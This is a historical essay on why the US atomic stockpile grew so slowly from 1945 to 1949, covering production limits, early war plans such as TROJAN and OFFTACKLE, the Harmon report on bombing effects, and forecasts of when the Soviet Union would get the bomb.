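Most of the well-known scientists left Los Alamos in 1945. Hewlett and Duncan describe the laboratory in early 1947 as "but a shell of the wartime organization". The housing, poor during the war, had become intolerable. Some of the AEC's advisers thought the remaining leaders were inexperienced and uninspired. In September 1945 a panel of scientists had listed the best opportunities for new weapons and reactors. Seventeen months later Oppenheimer concluded from the laboratories' reports that there had been "no real exploration of new weapons" and that nobody had built a new reactor.

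The departures did so much damage because the wartime bombs were laboratory products. The scientists had made only a few, often by trial and error. They left behind some assistants and technicians, some equipment and thousands of detailed reports, but no production lines or printed operating manuals. Their successors could not be sure of repeating the work. For example, they did not know whether explosive castings made in California would behave like those made at Los Alamos, or whether castings from 1945 would still work in 1948.

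Hewlett and Duncan called the work of 1946 "spiritless make-work". The Sandia staff spent much of that year preparing for the Bikini tests, and had hardly begun their intended job of engineering and assembling bombs when the AEC took over. Through the second half of 1947, Los Alamos still spent a large share of its effort on restarting and maintaining production. Much of the wartime production must therefore have lapsed, even though Groves had assigned the laboratory to build a stockpile.

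### More than a year without a policy

Without instructions from Washington, the Army avoided long-term commitments. At Oak Ridge it told the people running the town to plan only ninety to a hundred days ahead. The Army was also reluctant to pay for research that would be useful only after the war, including work on a separation process that would save Hanford's uranium. Bradbury submitted a full research plan for Los Alamos in late 1946, but at the new AEC only Bacher knew enough about weapons to judge it.

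Congress was meanwhile deciding who should own the programme, and the government was offering to place atomic energy under international control in stages. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations, where the Soviet Union blocked it. An international agency might have taken over any new plant, so there was less reason to build one. Oppenheimer, who had helped write the proposal behind Baruch's plan, was still reluctant in February 1947 to accept that the country would need to keep making bombs in peacetime. The effect on production was indirect, however, because Groves kept at least two of the three reactors making plutonium throughout 1946.

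Gerber says the Army took "essentially a caretaker position" and argues that its cost-cutting reduced output at both Hanford and Oak Ridge. The production figures support this only for Hanford, since Oak Ridge's output rose in 1946.

The AEC took charge on 1 January 1947, but the Senate did not confirm its members until 9 April. Senator Kenneth McKellar of Tennessee had an old grudge against Lilienthal, who had refused him influence over jobs at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. McKellar spent weeks trying to show that Lilienthal sympathised with communism. On 3 April the Senate voted 52 to 38 against sending the nominations back to committee, which in effect assured their confirmation.

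Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, who chaired the hearings, exaggerated when he complained that the delay had paralysed the AEC. The AEC's recommendation to Truman on production for 1947 was late, and Lilienthal had little time to deal with the military. But before the Senate confirmed its members, the AEC eased a labour dispute at Oak Ridge, hired a director of research and approved double shifts at the new initiator plant. The programme lost at most about three months of firm direction. Three months' production would have been nine bombs at the wartime forecast of three a month, but only one at the actual rate in the year to June 1947.

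### Truman's attitude to the bomb

Wellerstein argues in *What You May Not Know About Truman*, a summary of the 2025 book *The Most Awful Responsibility*, that the bomb horrified Truman. On this account, Truman thought Hiroshima was a military base, did not learn it was a city until 8 August 1945, and had no warning of the attack on Nagasaki. He then stopped the bombing because he feared he had lost control of the weapon. For the rest of his presidency, he largely kept the bomb out of military hands.

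The argument depends heavily on Truman's journal from the Potsdam conference of July 1945, in which he wrote that the target would be "a purely military one". In an interview with Thomas (2026) in *Q&A*, Wellerstein said that historians had tended to fill gaps in the record with whatever made sense in retrospect, and that this new reading was not definitive either.

Even if Wellerstein is right, Truman's horror explains who held the bombs and why nobody used them again, but not why there were so few. When Lilienthal told him in April 1947 how many bombs there were, Truman looked shocked, so he probably had not chosen that number. Within three months he had approved the year's production and a new series of tests, and in April 1948 he approved continued production at about the same level. He contributed to the slow growth mainly by not pressing for more bombs in 1945 and 1946.

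### Limits that money could not quickly remove

The main physical limits included Hanford's swollen graphite, the initiators' short life and the supply of ore. In the spring of 1947 the AEC expected to receive 3,125 tons of uranium oxide over the following year, mostly from the Congo, and to put nearly all of it into production on arrival. Most of the ore in the upper levels of the Congo mine would run out that year, and the mine might then have to close for another year while the company sank a new shaft. For most of 1946 the United States also had to share the ore equally with Britain, which had no immediate use for its half.

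Los Alamos already had more plutonium and uranium than it was putting into bombs, so the ore shortage did not limit the stockpile to 13. But the shortage did make officials cautious. In September 1947 Groves, by then a member of the committee that represented the armed forces to the AEC, said that ten times as many weapons would be desirable, but suggested keeping weapon requirements to a minimum until the country had REDOX, the separation process that would stop Hanford from wasting its uranium.

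Groves had quarrelled the day before with Walter Williams, the AEC's director of production, over why REDOX was not ready. Williams thought a plant would take three years. Groves replied that three years had been enough for the entire Manhattan Project, and Williams answered that the work had drifted under the Army. The evidence supports both men, since the Army had put little effort into REDOX and the AEC then let it drift until mid-1948.

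### From decision to output

The next table shows how long it took for a decision to expand to result in new production. For comparison, it includes the wartime B Reactor, timed from the Army's first inspection of the Hanford site.

| Project | Decision | Start of operation | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| B Reactor, wartime | December 1942 | September 1944 | 21 months |
| H Reactor | Spring 1947 | October 1949 | About 30 months |
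| DR Reactor | Spring 1947 | October 1950 | About 42 months |
| REDOX plant | Spring 1947 | January 1952 | Almost 5 years |
| B Reactor, restart | April 1948 | Summer 1948 | A few months |
| K-29 enrichment building | March 1949 | Mid-1951 (forecast) | About 27 months |
| Paducah enrichment plant | Late 1950 | 1952 | About 2 years |

Some of this time was peacetime slack. Workers had only begun clearing the site for the H reactor by March 1948, almost a year after the order, and it started about nineteen months later. When Carleton Shugg took over as the AEC's manager at Hanford in September 1947, he found that General Electric was not following construction closely, and on his third day he demanded overtime. By the following March, more than 10,000 construction workers were at Hanford.

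DR took longest for a different reason. It was almost complete by March 1949, about seventeen months after the AEC settled which reactors to build first. But it relied on D's water supply, and D was still running well, so the two could not run together until DR had its own waterworks.

The expansions of 1949 and 1950 are the best test of how fast the country could move when it wanted to, and even then the decisions took time. The AEC had considered an addition to the Oak Ridge plant since 1947 but did not approve K-29 until March 1949. In May the armed forces asked for a further increase, which would have required another enrichment plant and the waterworks for DR, costing at least $230 million. In July Truman ordered a review by the secretaries of state and defense and the chairman of the AEC.

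The Korean War removed most of the remaining hesitation, but output still responded slowly. Production of uranium-235 fell in fiscal 1951, then rose to more than twice its 1950 level in 1952 and thirteen times that level in 1955. With money and political support, the first large gains took about two years and the full effect about five.

Given these lead times, new plants could not have changed the count of June 1947. A reactor ordered in September 1945, just after the surrender, would have started in June 1947 at the wartime pace, or in March 1948 at H's pace. Its plutonium would have taken several more months to reach Los Alamos in quantity. The size of the stockpile in 1947 therefore depended on how well the country used its existing plants.

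Ordering the H reactor earlier could have enlarged the stockpile by 1950. If the AEC's predecessors had ordered it in September 1945 and built it at the same pace, it would have started nineteen months sooner. At its design power of 400 megawatts, it would have made about 205 more kilograms of plutonium by June 1950, enough for 33 Nagasaki cores or a larger number of the newer cores. It would also have used about 820 more metric tons of uranium, which the AEC would have struggled to find.

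### The forecast of 1945, carried forward

Carrying the Army's forecast of August 1945 forward gives an estimate of what the existing plants could have achieved if the wartime effort had continued. The calculation makes these assumptions:

- The Army completes one bomb in August 1945 and three in every month after that.
- Each core contains 6.2 kilograms of plutonium, as in the Nagasaki bomb, and no uranium.
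- The United States still uses two bombs at Bikini.
- For the estimate with reactor damage, Hanford's output follows Wellerstein's reconstruction until April 1947 and then continues at 9.4 kilograms a month.
- The whole fall in output counts as the result of damage, including any part that the Army caused by saving money.
- Los Alamos can shape all the plutonium into cores, and its suppliers can provide the other parts.

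There are 22 months from September 1945 to June 1947. The forecast therefore gives:

1 + (3 × 22) − 2 = 65 bombs

With the fall in reactor output, Hanford would have separated about 321 kilograms of plutonium by the end of June 1947. Subtracting the 25 kilograms used in the first four plutonium explosions leaves enough for about 48 bombs at 6.2 kilograms each.

Some plutonium would always have been in transit, in scrap or in experiments, so the third row of the table leaves out a fifth of the remaining plutonium. That fraction is a guess, since the actual share is not known.

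| Estimate | End of June 1947 | End of December 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| Three bombs a month | 65 | 83 |
| With the fall in reactor output | 48 | 57 |
| With a fifth of the plutonium also set aside | 38 | 45 |
| Actual | 13 | About 50 cores (January 1948) |

At the end of June 1947, the existing plants could have supported about three times as many bombs as the stockpile held, even after allowing for the reactor damage and a generous reserve.

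The total of 50 cores in January 1948 is the best evidence that the US could have built more than the earlier 13. Los Alamos added 37 cores in about seven months, more than five a month, while B Reactor was still shut and no new plant had opened. Most of the 50 were composites, but there was enough material for 45 to 57 cores even with the old all-plutonium design. Once Los Alamos had rebuilt its production lines, it used up much of the backlog of material within a year.

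The weakest assumption is that the suppliers could have kept up, especially with initiators. The 1945 forecast was for a bombing campaign that would have needed only three initiators a month, because crews would have dropped each bomb within weeks. Keeping a stockpile of 48 bombs ready, with each initiator replaced every 138 days, would have taken almost eleven a month. Three a month would have kept only about 14 bombs ready. This is close to the official count of 13 only by coincidence, because that count was based on cores, whether or not they had good initiators.

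The estimates of 38 and 48 are therefore for cores. There would have been fewer working bombs unless the Army had expanded initiator production soon after the war. The Army could have done this, since Monsanto and Los Alamos increased output in 1947 once the AEC made it urgent, but it would have taken scientists away from research.

### How much each cause contributed

The historians differ mainly in emphasis. Gerber calls the two years after the war a "production lull" and attributes it to the lack of a policy and to Army cost-cutting. Hewlett and Duncan also describe drift and low morale, but they attribute the fall in plutonium output to the damaged reactors and give more weight to the shortages of ore and bomb parts. Wellerstein's book is about Truman's control over the use of the bomb, and its argument is compatible with either explanation.

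In June 1947 the stockpile was 52 bombs short of the wartime forecast. The calculation divides that gap as follows:

| Cause | Bombs | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in reactor output | 17 | About a third |
| Plutonium in transit, scrap or experiments | 10 | About a fifth |
| Usable plutonium that nobody put into bombs | 25 | About half |

The first two causes were largely forced. The third resulted mostly from the choice to demobilise, because the country had the plutonium but no longer had enough people and production lines to turn it into bombs. Some of the fall in reactor output was probably also chosen, to save money, while some of the trouble with explosives and initiators would have occurred even with a full wartime staff. Allowing for both, a fair estimate is that about half of the shortfall in 1947 was forced and half chosen.

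To the extent that the slow growth was chosen, it was mostly through neglect. Nobody in Washington appears to have decided that 13 bombs were enough. Officials let the staff disperse and put off decisions while they waited for Congress and the United Nations. By 1947 the AEC could order more bombs, but the loss of staff had become a real constraint because it could not immediately replace the experienced people who had left Los Alamos in 1945.

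After the middle of 1947, more of the slow growth was forced. The AEC had made weapons its first priority and was spending heavily at Hanford, but most of the new capacity could not be ready before 1950. Until then, the stockpile grew because Los Alamos worked through its unused material and the Sandstone tests allowed it to make better cores. Ordering a reactor in 1945 might have added about 33 bombs to the 1950 stockpile of 299, or somewhat more with the newer cores. The delay in ordering new plants therefore affected the 1950 arsenal much less than the lapse in bomb production affected the 1947 arsenal.

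## How many bombs would have been enough to win a war

If the United States had kept up its wartime effort, it might have had cores for 38 to 48 bombs in June 1947 instead of 13. How much the extra bombs would have mattered in a war depends on the decisive quantity, the number of usable weapons needed to settle a given conflict. That number depends on the opponent's size, defences and closeness to defeat, and on the goal, since forcing a government to surrender takes more bombs than cutting off its fuel or deterring it from attacking.

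Japan surrendered after two atomic bombs, but it was already close to defeat. A naval blockade had cut off most of its imports, and conventional bombing had burned most of its large cities. On 9 August 1945, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, the Soviet Union attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria. Historians dispute how much the bombs and the Soviet attack each contributed to the surrender. Even against a blockaded country that could barely defend its airspace, two bombs may not have been enough without the Soviet attack.

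In April 1945 the American committee choosing Japanese targets looked for large urban areas at least three miles across. National Geographic (2020) writes that the planners wanted the first use to make the bomb's implications clear. Nobody in Washington knew that two bombs would be enough, and on 13 August the Army still expected up to seven more by the end of October.

### The requirement of September 1945

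The Army Air Forces, the part of the Army that became the Air Force in 1947, made the first estimate for a war with the Soviet Union. On 15 September 1945, less than two weeks after Japan's formal surrender, Major General Lauris Norstad of Army Air Forces headquarters sent Groves a study of how many bombs the country should keep. The study and Groves's reply are in *Correspondence (“Top Secret”) of the Manhattan Engineer District, 1942-1946* (Groves, 1945).

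Norstad's planners counted only the bombs that had to be ready when a war began, and made no estimate for a long war. They listed 66 Soviet cities of strategic importance, which made 95 percent of the country's aircraft and 97 percent of its tanks. Fifteen of these cities contained most of the major industries. The planners judged that three well-placed bombs would throw a modern city of any size into chaos. They therefore allotted three bombs each to ten of the fifteen cities, two each to four and one to the last, for a total of 39. Destroying all 66 cities outright would take 204 bombs, with as many as six for the largest.

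The planners added ten bombs for bases that an enemy might seize within range of the United States, and ten for choke points such as the Suez Canal and the Dardanelles. To allow for failures, they assumed that 35 percent of the bombers would be lost in the first attacks and that about three-quarters of the bombs dropped would fall close enough to the target. Multiplying 65 percent by 75 percent gives an overall success rate of about 49 percent, and the planners used 48.

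| Step | Minimum | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet cities attacked | 15 | 66 |
| Bombs for the cities | 39 | 204 |
| Bombs for enemy bases | 10 | 10 |
| Bombs for canals and straits | 10 | 10 |
| Bombs needed on target | 59 | 224 |
| Share expected to be effective | 48 percent | 48 percent |
| Bombs required in stock | 123 | 466 |

Groves answered on 26 September that the numbers were "excessive". The planners had assumed that each bomb would completely destroy four square miles, and he thought they should assume at least twice that area. He also objected to the standard of total destruction. He wrote that Hiroshima "no longer exists as a city", although the area of total destruction was much smaller than the city.

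Groves offered no figure of his own. But if one effective bomb per city were enough, and everything else in the calculation stayed the same, the minimum would fall to 73 and the ideal to 179:

(15 + 20) ÷ 0.48 ≈ 73

(66 + 20) ÷ 0.48 ≈ 179

A disagreement about how badly a bomb must damage a city could therefore change the ideal requirement by a factor of more than two. The planners also had poor information about the cities. Their population figures came from a 1939 census, and they could only guess how much industry had returned to areas that Germany had occupied. The difference in the requirement hardly mattered in 1945, when the stockpile at the end of the year was two bombs.

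### War plans from 1946 to 1949

The next estimate was higher. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012), the armed services' first joint war plan, written in 1946, would have used 196 bombs against 20 Soviet cities. The stockpile then held nine bombs, but the planners did not have access to the true figure and wrongly assumed that a large number would be available at once.

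The planners relied on the bomb because the Western armies were so small. In another plan from the same period, PINCHER, they expected the Soviet Union to field 113 divisions and its satellites 84, against 17 for the West. They expected to lose most of continental Europe whatever the bombers did.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent the AEC a formal statement of requirements on 17 December 1947, when the country had close to 50 cores. The official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (Condit 1996), gives the date and the type of bomb requested (the Nagasaki model) but not the number. That number would be a poor guide to how many bombs could win a war, because, according to Condit, the Joint Chiefs tailored their requests to what the AEC could produce until 1949.

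On 19 May 1948, when the stockpile held about 50 bombs, the Joint Chiefs approved HALFMOON, the first joint emergency plan they sent to the services as guidance. If the Soviet Union attacked, American and allied troops would fall back across Western Europe and leave through French and Italian ports. Within fifteen days, bombers would begin an atomic offensive from Britain, Egypt and Okinawa.

Two admirals doubted this approach. William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, pointed out that the president might not authorise the bomb. Louis Denfeld, the head of the Navy, had criticised an earlier draft because it would give up Europe's people and factories without a fight. He argued that if the atomic offensive then failed, the United States would have lost so many allies and positions that it might not win.

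TROJAN, which the Joint Chiefs approved on 28 January 1949, was the first plan with a detailed list of atomic targets. It allotted 133 bombs to industry in 70 Soviet cities, including eight for Moscow and seven for Leningrad. The first strike, of 20 to 25 bombs, would come by the ninth day of the war. The Joint Chiefs thought the existing stockpile and two months of wartime production would provide enough bombs for the plan. The official totals support this estimate. If the stockpile grew steadily between the June 1948 and June 1949 counts, it held about 120 bombs at the end of January and was gaining ten a month, so it would have reached 140 two months later.

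OFFTACKLE replaced TROJAN on 8 December 1949 and more than doubled the number of atomic bombs, to 292 in the first three months, along with 17,610 tons of conventional bombs. TROJAN had only directed attacks against vital parts of Soviet war industry, but the planners now wanted to "destroy" them and to slow the Soviet advance into Western Europe. They sought an 85 percent chance of completely destroying the key industrial targets. The stockpile held about 225 bombs that month, estimated the same way.

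Even with 292 bombs, the planners did not expect to win from the air alone. They thought that Western Europe would probably fall, that the Allies could not return for about two years, and that the return would require some 41 American divisions and 63 groups of tactical aircraft. They treated the atomic attack as the opening of a long war like World War II.

### The Harmon report

Forrestal, the secretary of defense, was sceptical of plans that relied so heavily on bombing. In late October 1948, Condit records, he wrote that air power could not win a war by itself. That week he had asked the Joint Chiefs whether the bombers could deliver the attack, and what it would do to the Soviet war effort and will to fight.

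A committee of six officers, two from each service, studied the effects of TROJAN's opening phase, in which bombers would attack 30 cities in the first two weeks and the other 40 by the thirtieth day. Led by Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force, the committee reported on 12 May in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949). It was instructed to assume that all 133 bombs arrived. A less censored copy of the report shows that it also assumed a bombing error of 3,000 feet, meaning that half the bombs would fall within that distance of the aiming point.

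The committee estimated the damage in two ways. For seven industries and services on which it had enough information, it checked which plants lay within reach of each explosion. For industry as a whole, it calculated how much of the country's urban area the bombs would damage, on the assumption that factories are mostly where people live. The first method gave these results, each with at least a 70 percent chance of being achieved:

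| Industry | Share of capacity put out of use |
|---|---|
| High-octane aviation fuel | 100 percent |
| Oil refining | 76 percent |
| Aircraft engines | 68 percent |
| Aircraft assembly | 59 percent |
| Synthetic rubber | 57 percent |
| Raw steel | 45.5 percent |
| Machine tools | 24 percent |
| Electricity generation | 1 percent |

The second method gave a loss of 20 to 30 percent of industry as a whole. The committee combined the two methods, allowed for indirect effects, and settled on 30 to 40 percent. It warned that the percentages were more precise than the information justified, and that the Soviet Union could repair some of the damage unless further attacks followed.

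The bombs could have killed as many as 2.7 million of the 28 million people in the 70 cities and injured another 4 million. The Strategic Bombing Survey, the American government's study of the air war, estimated that Allied bombing killed some 300,000 German civilians in the whole war. TROJAN could therefore have killed up to nine times as many people in a month.

The officers still did not expect surrender. The attack "would not, per se, bring about capitulation", they wrote, or seriously weaken the Soviet leaders' control of the country. They thought that for most Soviet citizens the bombing would confirm official propaganda about foreign enemies and increase the will to fight. A minority might hope for liberation, but could do little unless Allied troops and propaganda quickly took advantage of the shock.

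The bombing would also not stop the Soviet army's first advances into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, because those advances would use supplies the army already had. Shortages would come later, first of fuel and then of aircraft and other equipment. Their timing depended on Soviet reserves, which the committee knew little about.

Harmon and colleagues nonetheless wanted more bombs. They called the atomic bomb the only means of quickly doing serious damage to Soviet war industry, and thought its early use would greatly reduce Allied casualties. They believed it could shorten a war but not win one alone. They recommended every reasonable effort to deliver as many bombs as possible to suitable targets.

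Some of the report's conclusions are more reliable than others. The estimates of physical damage rest on an explicit method, but they are too high for a real attack because they assume that every bomb reached its target. The judgement about Soviet morale rests on interviews and reading. When the Joint Chiefs forwarded the report in July, they called this judgement an informed opinion on an "abstruse and controversial matter", though they generally agreed with the report's conclusions. Germany's experience supported the committee's caution, since its production of essential war materials had risen under bombing until 1944.

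The Air Force had been more optimistic, forecasting in its own study that destroying TROJAN's targets would halve Soviet industrial output. In March 1949, however, the Joint Intelligence Committee, which served the Joint Chiefs, found that the evidence did not support that figure.

### Whether the bombers would get through

The Joint Chiefs gave Forrestal's question about delivery to General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the Air Force, who reported in December 1948 that the attack could go ahead as planned. He thought Soviet anti-aircraft guns were ineffective above 25,000 feet and that Soviet radar gave too little warning for fighters to intercept the bombers. Denfeld replied that the United States knew too little about Soviet defences to justify such confidence. Both men had an interest in the answer, because the Air Force and the Navy were competing for a shrinking budget. The Joint Intelligence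 Committee mostly sided with Denfeld. It found Vandenberg's description of the defences broadly accurate, but thought the information behind it was so limited that the defences might be stronger than he believed.

The Joint Chiefs then turned to the new Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, which used scientific analysis to settle disputes of this kind. Its report of 8 February 1950 examined how OFFTACKLE would work that May. The group had so little information about Soviet air defences that it invented two versions, one weaker and one stronger, and tested the plan against both.

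The group concluded that 70 to 85 percent of the aircraft carrying atomic bombs would drop them in the target areas. It expected about 30 percent of the bombers to be lost at night and 50 percent by day. These estimates are consistent only if some of the losses came after the bombs were dropped. Each bomb could destroy between half and two-thirds of an industrial target. Supply problems and bomber losses made the conventional part of the attack infeasible.

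By these estimates, 204 to 248 of OFFTACKLE's 292 bombs would have reached their target areas. If the loss rate applied to each mission, delivering them all at night would have meant losing nearly 90 bombers from a force of little more than 200. The group also said its conclusion depended on correcting several weaknesses. Britain had too few bomber bases and too few defences around them, and the Air Force was short of transport aircraft and of fuel stored overseas.

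Harmon's committee worked out what would happen if only some of TROJAN's bombs reached their targets. The next table gives the committee's rounded results, so the last row shows 3 million deaths instead of 2.7 million.

| Share of bombs delivered | Bombs on target | Industry affected, at most | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 33 | 9 percent | 750,000 |
| 50 percent | 67 | 18 percent | 1,500,000 |
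| 75 percent | 100 | 27 percent | 2,250,000 |
| 100 percent | 133 | 35 percent | 3,000,000 |

At the delivery rates estimated in 1950, TROJAN would have affected about 25 to 30 percent of Soviet industry. If the full attack would not have brought surrender, neither would this smaller one.

### Whether there was a threshold

In the committee's table, each additional quarter of the bombs adds about the same damage and about the same number of deaths. The table therefore shows no threshold at which the number of bombs becomes enough to settle the war.

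The committee's result is weak evidence against a threshold, because its method made that result almost inevitable. It assumed that each bomb would wreck a fixed area, so doubling the number of bombs doubled the area wrecked. It could not calculate whether an economy or a government might suddenly collapse after losing enough cities at once, but it expected a rapid attack to worsen the effects, since survivors would have to fight fires, treat the injured and find food and shelter all at once.

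The number of bombs considered necessary kept changing. The TROJAN war plan called for 133 bombs, the number the country was about to have. OFFTACKLE, a plan for a war in fiscal 1950, called for 292, and the country had 299 when that year ended. The planners were apparently fitting targets to the expected supply of bombs as much as working out what it would take to win.

Planners kept finding targets. Harmon's committee found in May 1949 that the TROJAN plan would do little damage to Soviet electric power, and by December the planners had added power stations to the target list. In June 1949 the Joint Chiefs for the first time based their production request on their estimate of wartime needs, and they asked for more bombs than the AEC could make. The officials who reviewed the request for Truman listed several reasons for it, including the success of the Sandstone tests, growing supplies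 of raw material, and early estimates that atomic bombs could be used economically against small targets.

Target lists kept growing after the monopoly ended. TROJAN's planners had chosen 70 cities. Seven years later, the Strategic Air Command's *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (June 1956) listed 1,209 aiming points in one of its allocations, on airfields as well as industrial areas.

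A threshold is more plausible for narrower goals. Soviet aviation fuel came from so few refineries that TROJAN's bombs could have put all of them out of use, and the committee suggested making oil the main target. Losing the refineries would have grounded much of the Soviet air force once its fuel reserves ran out. A few bombs might also have been enough to set back the Soviet atomic programme, but in May 1949 the United States could not have assigned bombs to the programme's sites, however many it had, because it knew too little about them.

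Deterring a war may also take fewer bombs than winning one. A government that would fight on after losing 70 cities might still avoid starting a war in which it would lose five. The size of the American stockpile was secret, so Soviet leaders had to guess, and one guess published in January 1947 was about ten times too high. TROJAN's planners also cared about deterrence, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they wrote that the Soviet Union must not have "the slightest doubt" that the United States would use the bomb. Even the nine bombs of 1946 may have been enough to deter a war, but a count of bombs can't establish when the stockpile became large enough, because that depends on what Soviet leaders believed.

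### When the stockpile reached each figure

The table compares the requirements with the official stockpile. The dates in the last column are estimates based on steady growth between the 30 June counts each year.

| Requirement | Bombs required | Stockpile at the time | When the stockpile reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army Air Forces minimum, September 1945 | 123 | 2 at the end of the year | February 1949 |
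| Army Air Forces ideal, September 1945 | 466 | 2 at the end of the year | July 1951 |
| First joint plan, 1946 | 196 | 9 | September 1949 |
| TROJAN, January 1949 | 133 | About 120 | March 1949 |
| OFFTACKLE, December 1949 | 292 | About 225 | June 1950 |

The stockpile met none of these requirements before 1949, and had met only two, the Army Air Forces minimum and TROJAN, by the time of the Soviet test that August.

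The dates would be later if only bombs ready for use were counted. Norstad's planners wanted at least 123 available at the start of a war. In June 1950 the assembly teams could have prepared between 42 and 126 in ten days, so this 1945 minimum was met in practice in mid-1950 at the earliest. TROJAN's requirement was easier to meet because the plan spread the attack over a month. At the pace of Operation Ajax, the seven teams of January 1949 could have prepared 42 bombs in ten days, more than the first strike required, and 126 in thirty days, just short of the plan's total of 133.

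None of these planners said how many bombs would achieve the most ambitious goal, Soviet surrender through bombing alone. Harmon's committee thought 133 bombs on target would not achieve it, and OFFTACKLE's planners still expected to need an invasion after dropping 292. By the military's own estimates, the United States did not have enough bombs to win this way at any time up to 1950.

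## How long the American monopoly lasted

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 until the Soviet test on 29 August 1949, a little over 49 months. The table divides this period by the official stockpile counts. The last figure is an estimate based on steady growth after June 1949.

| Period | Months | Bombs at start and end |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July 1945 to June 1946 | 11.5 | 0 to 9 |
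| July 1946 to June 1947 | 12 | 9 to 13 |
| July 1947 to June 1948 | 12 | 13 to 50 |
| July 1948 to June 1949 | 12 | 50 to 170 |
| July to 29 August 1949 | 2 | 170 to about 190 |

For almost half of the monopoly, the United States held 13 bombs or fewer. If the stockpile grew steadily between counts, it passed 100 at the end of November 1948, nine months before the monopoly ended.

A lower threshold gives a longer period, since the United States already had 50 cores in January 1948, about twenty months before the monopoly ended. But its assembly teams could have readied far fewer bombs at short notice.

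### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

Most American officials expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed the government's wartime research, warned that a country with good scientists and engineers could catch up in three or four years. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years. Forecasts by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and its predecessor fell between these two estimates. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, by the CIA historian Donald Steury (2005), traces those forecasts from 1946 onwards.

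| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | Late 1947 to late 1948 |
| Groves | 1945 | As late as 1965 |
| Soviet government (its own target) | 1946 | About January 1948 |
| CIA's predecessor | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| CIA's predecessor | June 1947 | January 1950 at the earliest |
| CIA | December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, probably not before 1953 |
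| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

Bush and Conant came closest to predicting when the monopoly would end, although even their later date was almost a year too early. Steury points out that the CIA's forecasts became less accurate as they became more precise. The agency repeated its estimate of mid-1953 on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. According to Burr (2009), one of its offices repeated it again on 20 September, three weeks after the test.

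By then other parts of the government had evidence of a Soviet test. On 3 September an Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska had collected radioactive dust on its filters. Burr (2019) recounts that six days later the CIA's own director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave Truman a report that listed an atomic explosion in Asia as the first possible cause. Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. The following month Hillenkoetter told the congressional atomic energy committee that the CIA had been wrong by only "a few months", counting from the earliest date it had given for a Soviet bomb. Senator McMahon, the chairman, then read out the later date that the CIA had called most probable.

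In their forecast of June 1947, the analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had at most a small experimental reactor, a stage the United States had reached in December 1942, and that it would then keep pace with the Manhattan Project. The Americans had needed 31 months to get from that reactor to the Trinity test, and 31 months from June 1947 is January 1950. The method worked, but the analysts counted from too late a date. The first Soviet reactor had started in Moscow on 25 December 1946, and 31 months after that is late July 1949, about a month before the actual test.

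### How the Soviet Union caught up

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turned a small wartime project into a crash programme under Lavrenti Beria, his security chief. The first Soviet test came four years and nine days later, sooner than Washington had expected. The historian David Holloway notes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the programme still missed its official target by 20 months.

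The CIA had picked up signs of the delay. The July 1948 forecast, in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, mentions that lack of progress had seriously disturbed "the highest Soviet authority" in the summer of 1947. This was probably true, but the programme was behind a schedule far more ambitious than the analysts imagined.

American officials who estimated how long the monopoly would last made their biggest mistake about uranium. They relied on prewar geological surveys, which showed little rich ore in the Soviet Union, and knew that the United States and Britain had bought up most of the rich ore elsewhere. They thought this shortage cancelled out whatever Moscow might gain from spies or from the German scientists it had recruited. But Soviet miners were working usable deposits in the Urals by 1946, and the Soviet programme made do with ore that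 often contained only 1 to 2 percent uranium.

Calcium production at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, should have changed the forecast. A chemical plant there was making 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which refiners can use to extract uranium metal. The United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Steury writes that this supply could have supported as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. At Hanford's ratio of four tons of uranium to each kilogram of plutonium, that would yield 15 kilograms of plutonium a month, enough for two Nagasaki cores. The analysts knew about the calcium, but they trusted their estimate of the ore reserves more.

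American estimates of the Soviet uranium supply did not justify expecting the first Soviet bomb as late as analysts did. In June 1947 they credited the Soviet Union with 514 tons of uranium oxide, which contains about 435 tons of uranium. A Hanford reactor held about 200 tons of uranium, and the plutonium for one Nagasaki core came from about 25 tons. The ore shortage was a good reason to expect a small Soviet arsenal, but the estimated stock was enough for a first bomb. By July 1949, according to an estimate held by the National Security Archive, American analysts put the accumulated stock at 1,325 tons or more. They also had evidence of a finished plant that looked designed to extract plutonium, but they still gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb.

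Spies helped the Soviets most with the design of the bomb. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos. David Greenglass and Theodore Hall also spied there. As Sarah Pruitt describes, the American government publicly identified Hall only in the 1990s, when it released decrypted Soviet messages. According to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, Beria received a detailed plan of the implosion bomb in October 1945 for Soviet scientists to copy. The Americans had spent the year before Trinity finding out whether implosion could work.

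Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union "a year or two". Steury adds that Soviet scientists also benefited from what the United States had published and from knowing that a bomb was possible. They still had to make their own plutonium, and they took 32 months to go from their first reactor to their first bomb, almost exactly as long as the Americans. The Soviet Union had just lost much of its industry to the war and had poorer ore, so it would probably have needed longer without help.

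If the Soviet test had come one or two years later, between August 1950 and August 1951, the American stockpile would by then have held roughly 320 to 500 bombs. The United States would have held a monopoly with more than 100 bombs for 21 to 33 months instead of nine.

### What Moscow knew about American production

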